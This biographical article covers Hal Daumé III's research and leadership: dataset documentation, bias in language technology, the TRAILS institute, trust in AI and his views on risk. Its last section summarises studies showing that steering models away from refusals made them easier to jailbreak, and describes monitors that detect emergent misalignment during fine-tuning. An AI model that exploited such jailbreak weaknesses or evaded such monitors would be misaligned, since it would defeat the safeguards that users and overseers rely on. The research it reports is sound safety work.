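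The main difficulty with datasheets is the work involved. Writing one takes time and may expose a company to legal risk, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Software could fill in some of the answers, but "Datasheets for Datasets" argues against automating the process because the questions are meant to make creators think, ideally before they collect any data. It recommends instead that organisations adapt the questions to their existing procedures, even if this sometimes means recording less. The paper also acknowledges that a datasheet does not prove that its contents are true, and that people who assemble a dataset from websites may be unable to find out who is in it or ask for consent.

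The idea spread quickly. By January 2020, Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting datasheets internally, and Google researchers had developed "model cards", which document trained models in a similar way. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined how fully creators had completed 7,433 dataset cards, a shorter relative of the datasheet, on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Creators wrote the least in the section on considerations for using the data, which covers social impact and bias and is closest to the original purpose of datasheets.

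### What "bias" means

In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas, Daumé and Wallach collected 146 papers about bias in NLP systems that handle written text. For each paper, they recorded which harms it cited as motivation and which its measurements or remedies actually addressed.

The papers' motivations often did not match their methods. About 21% of the papers mentioned allocative harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Another 16% gave a vague reason or none. Papers on the same task often meant different things by "bias", and many never explained why the behaviour they measured was harmful. Few drew on research outside NLP about how language relates to social status.

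Blodgett and her co-authors made three recommendations. Researchers should ground their work in that outside literature. They should state which system behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They should also work with the communities that a system affects to study how people use language in practice, and question who has the power to decide how the system works.

Their main example was African American English. Suppose a filter for abusive posts wrongly removes more posts by its speakers than by other people. Calling the filter "biased" leaves unclear whether the harm is that the speakers lose a chance to be heard or that the filter treats their language as offensive. The distinction affects the remedy. An engineer could equalise the rate of wrongful removals by deleting more harmless posts by everyone else, which would close the gap without helping the speakers.

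The recommendation that takes the least effort is also the easiest to follow superficially, because an author can add a sentence about harm to a paper without changing the experiment. Working with a community takes time and skills that many NLP researchers lack. One answer is to collaborate with people who have those skills. In *Language (Technology) Is Power* (2020), a TWIML podcast episode named after the paper, Daumé discussed ways to involve domain experts.

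The critique does not seem to have changed the field's habits quickly. In 2023, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reviewed 90 tests that use prompts or sentence templates to look for bias in language models, and found that the tests' designers often did not state clearly what they were trying to measure. The problem was still common, although the review cannot show whether practice was improving, because some of the tests were older than the 2020 paper. Some of Daumé's own later work is more explicit, such as *FairPrism* (2023), which he wrote with eight co-authors and which is subtitled "Evaluating Fairness-Related Harms in Text Generation".

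### Listening to speakers of African American Language

In his 2016 post, Daumé had guessed that speech recognition would make far more errors for people who did not speak "status quo academic English". Researchers at Stanford later found that speech recognisers from five large companies, including Microsoft, transcribed African American speakers less accurately than white speakers. Daumé told Moehring that Microsoft chose to study variation in speech more broadly rather than correct only this gap. It began consulting linguists in different parts of the world about which kinds of speech to collect. He said he knew something about how English varied in the United States but had "no idea" about Germany.

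*Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies' Performance Disparities on African American Language Speakers* (Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) examined how these failures affected people, which error rates alone could not show. Daumé was the fourth of six authors. The study interviewed 19 speakers of African American Language, its name for the varieties of English associated with Black Americans. The speakers reported that they often had to change the way they spoke to get a system to work, which the paper called "invisible labor". They also connected the failures to the absence of people like them from the design process and the data.

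Nineteen interviews cannot show how common these experiences are, but they do reveal a weakness in the usual measurements. If users change their speech until a voice assistant understands them, the assistant may record a success, and the company may conclude that the gap has narrowed when users are only adapting their speech more. The study also follows the 2020 recommendation to engage with affected communities, which three of its authors (Blodgett, Daumé and Wallach) had helped write.

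### Conferences and speaking invitations

Daumé also worked on who took part in research. Three weeks after his post on bias, he wrote in *Workshops and mini-conferences* (2016) that he preferred workshops built around invited speakers, but that organisers could easily end up inviting only their friends. He suggested that they submit a list of possible speakers with their proposal so that reviewers could check it for a range of ideas and backgrounds.

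In 2017 he joined the leadership committee of a diversity group at Microsoft Research. He and Katherine Heller were diversity and inclusion chairs of NeurIPS in 2018, and in that role they ran a survey on demographics and inclusion at the conference. They published a summary of the responses, and Daumé later recommended the summary on his home page to people organising other events.

Daumé also set conditions for accepting invitations to speak. In *FAQ*, he says that he declines events whose organisers are all men, panels and workshops without a diverse group of speakers, and talk series with a poor record. When he declines, he suggests other people to invite. He says he set the conditions partly because he had organised all-male panels himself, and that he published them partly "to hold myself accountable".

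An organiser loses little if Daumé is easy to replace, and the policy can add to the workload of the people he recommends. He acknowledges that members of underrepresented groups already receive too many requests for this kind of service, but offers no solution beyond asking everyone to balance their priorities.

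## Directing the TRAILS Institute

The University of Maryland announced TRAILS on 4 May 2023, with Daumé as director and lead investigator. The institute runs on a five-year, $20 million award, ending in May 2028, from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards and measurement. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023), TRAILS was one of seven new AI institutes with a combined $140 million in funding.

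Maryland's partners are George Washington University, Morgan State University in Baltimore and Cornell University. Morgan State led community projects about AI in education, and Cornell contributed Valerie Reyna, who studies human judgment. NIST staff agreed to help develop tests and measures of trustworthiness. GW Today's *Researchers at the Heart of AI Look to the Future* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers were taking part by March 2026.

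The institute began with four lines of research. The last column of the table gives a related project for each, funded by a seed grant that TRAILS awarded in August 2026.

| Research line | Leader at launch | Aim | Related project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory AI | Katie Shilton, Maryland | Involve the people an AI system affects in its design, deployment and oversight | Students help design a certificate in responsible AI for public health |
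| Algorithms | Tom Goldstein, Maryland | Build learning methods that reflect those people's values and interests | Faster and safer predictions for autonomous drones |
| How people make sense of AI | David Broniatowski, George Washington | Study how people interpret AI systems and when they trust them | Which explanations rebuild trust after an AI system fails |
| Participatory governance | Susan Ariel Aaronson, George Washington | Study how the public can take part in governing data and AI | How local governments put broad AI principles into practice |

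Goldstein is the only computer scientist among the four leaders. Shilton works on technology ethics, Broniatowski on systems engineering and Aaronson on international affairs.

### Trust that matches trustworthiness

Daumé told Roadmap that trust is roughly a willingness to hand something over to someone else at real risk to oneself, so it isn't needed when nothing can go wrong. For example, a driver who follows Google Maps trusts it not to lead the car into a river.

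At the launch of TRAILS, Daumé said that people can trust AI systems too much or too little. Some rely on a system for things it cannot do, and may give up power to one that does not act in their interest, while others avoid a system that would have helped them. The institute's goal was for people to trust a system as much as it deserves.

This argument implies that people should sometimes trust AI less, but the institute's publicity is not always so careful. In its announcement of new grants, TRAILS (2025) described research that would "increase trust in AI" over time, and Daumé warned that people who do not trust AI will not want to use it. By his argument, that is a problem only if the AI deserves their trust.

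Matching trust to a system's average reliability is also not enough. Suppose a program labels 100 claims as true or false and gets 80 right. If a user accepts 80 of its answers at random and reverses the other 20, the user's trust matches the program's accuracy, but only 68 of the final answers are right, 64 from accepting correct labels and 4 from reversing wrong ones. Accepting everything would have given 80. To get more than 80 right, the user has to recognise which answers are wrong.

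In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Chenglei Si, Daumé and five colleagues had 80 crowdworkers check whether claims were true. Some used search results, and others read a language model's verdict and explanation. Those who read explanations worked significantly faster than those who used search, with similar accuracy. But they tended to believe the explanation even when it was wrong.

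The researchers then tried two remedies. Having the model explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced over-reliance, but people still did not do significantly better than with search. Showing people search results and an explanation together worked no better than showing them search results alone. Si and colleagues concluded that explanations were not yet a reliable replacement for reading the sources, especially when a mistake could do serious harm.

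The models in the experiment date from early 2024 at the latest, and current ones are far more capable. Better models give fewer wrong explanations, so the overall comparison with search might now have a different result. The finding about over-reliance depends less on the model's accuracy, because it concerns what readers do when the model is wrong, and fewer errors would not by themselves make readers better at noticing those that remain.

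In a 2023 study of question-answering systems, Navita Goyal, Daumé and seven colleagues found that people relied on answers even when they lacked the background to check them. Giving them that background helped them catch errors but also made them more confident in their judgments, including the wrong ones.

In the other experiment, published in 2024, Goyal, Daumé and two colleagues studied biased models. A model can be biased directly, by using a protected feature such as gender, or indirectly, by using a proxy that correlates with that feature. Explanations helped people notice direct bias but not indirect bias, and with either kind they tended to make people agree more with the biased model. When the bias was indirect, telling people about it, or about the link between the proxy and the protected feature, helped them recognise unfairness and make fairer decisions.

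All three experiments are mainly about overtrust, and they concern one person judging one system. Daumé's account of trust is broader. He told Roadmap that he trusts a passing truck not to swerve into him, although he knows nothing about the driver, because of licensing, insurance, rules on how trucks are built and a phone number on the back for complaints. He thinks AI needs similar infrastructure, but AI is harder for such infrastructure to keep up with. At the institute's annual conference in March 2026, he gave a five-year-old's definition of "trusted" as "is there to help me". He took this to mean that a system should benefit the people who use it or are affected by it, which even a perfectly accurate system can fail to do.

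### Participation in practice

Daumé bases his case for participation on this view of trust. He told Roadmap that people are very unlikely to trust things they have no say in, and that a few hundred people of similar backgrounds at OpenAI were making decisions that affected a great many others.

*Care, Wisdom, and Civics* (2026) is an example of the method. Lovely-Frances Domingo, Daumé, Shilton and three colleagues worked with volunteers who moderate two strictly run Reddit forums, one for history questions and one for legal advice. They used value sensitive design, in which researchers first identify what people care about in their work and then consider what technology could support it. They interviewed moderators repeatedly, interpreted the answers using virtue ethics, and compared the values they identified with what language models can and cannot do.

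The moderators' work centred on the values of care, wisdom and civics. The researchers thought current models might be well suited to supporting care in handling sensitive content and wisdom in relating a post to its context. Many aspects of civics, which concerns building a community, were hard for models to support. A tool designed only to remove rule-breaking posts would not help with much of this work.

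Moderators influenced the study's guidelines for designing moderation tools, but the builders of a future tool would still decide whether to follow them.

The standard objection to participatory projects is that they often consult people without giving them any power. Sherry Arnstein made this point about American urban programs in 1969. She ranked types of citizen participation on a ladder and classed consultation as tokenism, because officials can ask for opinions and then ignore them. The objection is strongest where people cannot refuse the technology. In another 2026 study, Daumé, Shilton and four colleagues spoke to 19 people with disabilities about job interviews assessed by AI. Participants described systems that favoured "normal" characteristics, invaded their privacy and left them knowing much less than the employer. Researchers can report these complaints, but applicants who want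 the job may still have to take the interview.

Some projects give participants more control. In *Say It My Way* (2026), Farnaz Zamiri Zeraati, Daumé and three colleagues invited 11 blind people to customise an app that answers questions about pictures. Over 418 interactions, the participants tried different instructions to get the answers they wanted, though they could not change how the app was built. The app's responses were typically ten times as long as what participants had typed or said, and conversations took up to 21 turns.

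At the March 2026 conference, Michael Madaio of Google described a way to give communities influence earlier. His team held workshops in three South Asian countries, where participants helped design five measures for judging AI output. Evaluators from elsewhere might accept a picture because it shows the right landmark and miss cultural details that are wrong or insulting. A community that helps set a measure has some control over what counts as success, if the company then uses that measure.

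The closest thing to a reply from TRAILS is a project by Shilton and María Isabel Magaña to define successful participation. They will develop measures of success, apply them to projects at TRAILS and other NSF institutes, and publish case studies, according to the University of Maryland's *TRAILS Announces 11 Broader Impact Awards*. This could show how often participants changed a design, if the measures include that. The institute's original plan also called for ethnographers to study TRAILS itself and document how technical choices affect governance.

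### What the money has paid for

TRAILS gives part of its money to researchers at the four universities as seed grants, which pay for early work that could attract larger outside funding. It has held four rounds of these grants.

| Announced | Projects | Total | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 8 | Just over $1.5 million | About $190,000 |
| Later in 2024 | 5 | $685,000 | $137,000 |
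| July 2025 | 7 | Just over $750,000 | About $107,000 |
| August 2026 | 5 | Just over $515,000 | About $103,000 |

The figures for the first two rounds come from TRAILS's *News* and Maryland Today's *New AI Seed Grants Support Trustworthy Tech*. The 25 seed grants total about $3.45 million. In March 2026, TRAILS added 11 Broader Impact Awards of up to $25,000 each for projects such as training for librarians in AI search tools, help for families of children in special education, and a game show in which teams learn when to trust an AI system. Together, the grants and awards total less than a fifth of the $20 million.

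The 2025 projects included a study of how people used language models and other sources when deciding whether to evacuate during that year's Los Angeles wildfires. Another project examined how potential jurors judge whether AI output is too similar to a copyrighted work. Most of the announcements describe plans, so they are weak evidence of results. The clearest success is the funding that followed a seed grant to adapt AI teaching tools to music, art and physical education. Broniatowski, the deputy director, said this work led to further grants, including $4.5 million from the Gates and Walton foundations for mathematics teaching.

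The government had committed $17,190,049 of the award, or 86%, by September 2025, according to HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a record on a site that tracks public funding. That was less than halfway through the five years. The government had paid at most that much by then, because agencies commit money before they pay it out. University of Maryland's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)* gives a much lower figure, $7,626,273 "to date", without saying when that was. HigherGov lists the same amount in a breakdown by budget account, so it is probably an older or partial total.

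### How the mission statement changed

In 2023 the institute's stated mission was to change what drives AI, from technological innovation to ethics, human rights and the views of "communities whose voices have previously been marginalized". In July 2025 TRAILS said it wanted AI practice to encourage "tech innovation and competitiveness" through science focused on "human rights and human flourishing". The institute now wanted to promote innovation rather than make it less dominant, and its statement no longer mentioned marginalised communities.

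Descriptions of the institute's mission varied in 2026. In March the institute described a move from "tech first" to "people first", with AI that promotes human rights and serves its users. The same month, GW Today described the mission in nearly the same words as in 2023, including feedback from communities but without the word "marginalized". In August TRAILS wrote about making AI technically advanced, trustworthy, accountable and "aligned with society's needs".

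None of these announcements gives a reason for the changes. The grants changed less than the language. The July 2025 round still paid for a study in which young people, parents and teachers would help define AI literacy, and several of the March 2026 awards funded work with schools and families.

### The university's own institute

Daumé became the first director of another institute, AIM, in April 2024. AIM belongs to the University of Maryland and is responsible for teaching as well as research, while TRAILS is a partnership of four universities with a federal grant that ends in 2028. Maryland Today's *UMD Launches Institute Focused on Ethical AI Development* listed new AI degrees, a computing cluster and courses for students in every subject among AIM's plans.

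The university later said it would hire 40 faculty members to support AIM, one of the largest expansions in its history. The University of Maryland's *UMD Hiring 40 Faculty Members for AI Institute* reported that the university and its partners planned to invest more than $100 million over ten years. Candidates needed a strong research interest in accessibility, sustainability, social justice or learning. In February 2026 the University of Maryland (2026) announced AIM's first five core faculty, who work in philosophy, bioengineering, computer science, public health and political science. Three of them were due to arrive that summer.

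### Public statements on risk and regulation

In his Roadmap interview of early 2024, Daumé said, "I definitely don't subscribe to the existential risk camp," referring to people who worry that AI could destroy humanity. He saw "zero evidence" that a rogue AI was close to deciding that people were in its way and killing them, and noted that robots could barely pick up a plate. He was more concerned about people who use AI for hacking or misinformation, and about the harm AI systems were already doing.

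He did agree with that camp that AI systems are often "underconstrained", meaning that their instructions leave a great deal unsaid. Someone who asks an image generator for a winter scene with a fireplace probably won't mind if it adds a cat, but may well mind if it adds a naked person. Users cannot list every such expectation, so the system has to share some of their assumptions. Daumé equated this with the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want.

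These remarks are about the AI of early 2024, which was much less capable than today's. Daumé has often spoken about risk since then, but the titles in his list of talks do not show whether his view of existential risk has changed. He says he gave versions of a talk called "Generative AI: How Does It Work and What Are the Real Risks?" between December 2023 and December 2025, to audiences including CIA University, federal prosecutors in Maryland and an advisory committee of the Department of Commerce. In May 2026 he joined a panel in Baltimore after a screening of the documentary *The AI Doc*.

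He told Roadmap that existing harms probably called for some new regulations or better enforcement of old ones. He was pessimistic about the United States passing an AI law, since it had not even passed a general data privacy law. He was surprised that President Biden had issued an executive order on AI in 2023, and by what it required, but he pointed out that Congress would have to fund its implementation. By then he had discussed AI publicly with Don Beyer, a member of Congress from Virginia, and taken part in a White House and NIST roundtable on responsible AI research.

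In public, Daumé has most consistently argued that AI should help people do things instead of replacing them. He told Roadmap that if he could change one thing, people would stop worrying about "autonomous AI systems" and build systems that assist. He argued that automation often starts from a poor understanding of the job. A self-driving truck can drive, for example, but truck drivers also repair their trucks. He gave a talk called "Forget Automation, Let's Augment" at a scientific meeting in February 2024 and again at a World Bank symposium in September 2025.

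That September he also appeared with the university's president at *The Washington Post*'s Global AI Summit in New York, which the university sponsored. According to AIM's *‘Make AI a Force That Is Uplifting for All,’ UMD Leaders Urge*, he said that the key question was how to make AI "uplifting for all of society", and that technology alone could not answer it. He presented universities as well suited to this task.

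### The Schmidt Sciences grant and work on alignment

Daumé's grant from Schmidt Sciences supports more technical work. In March 2026 he spoke at its meeting on trustworthy AI about "Causally Grounded Inference-Time Intervention for Robust Model Alignment". Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists a project with the same title, which is almost certainly his. An inference-time intervention, also called steering, changes a model's behaviour without further training by adjusting its internal activity while it runs.

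In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), Goyal and Daumé found a serious weakness in such methods. They steered language models to stop refusing harmless requests. This worked without damaging the models' general abilities, and the models often still refused harmful requests. But it also made them much easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving harmful answers. A developer who ran only the usual tests would have trusted the steered models too much, because the failure appeared when requests differed from those in the tests. Daumé had studied a related problem in domain adaptation.

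In another 2026 paper, Huy Nghiem, Daumé and two colleagues tried to detect emergent misalignment, in which extra training on a narrow task makes a model behave dangerously in unrelated situations. They tracked seven features of the internal activity of four small open models during this training. On 468 saved versions of the models, their monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous cases and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. Harmless training could also change internal activity substantially, but the pattern across all seven features still distinguished it from dangerous training. The researchers cautioned that the monitors might need recalibrating before use on models trained in other ways.
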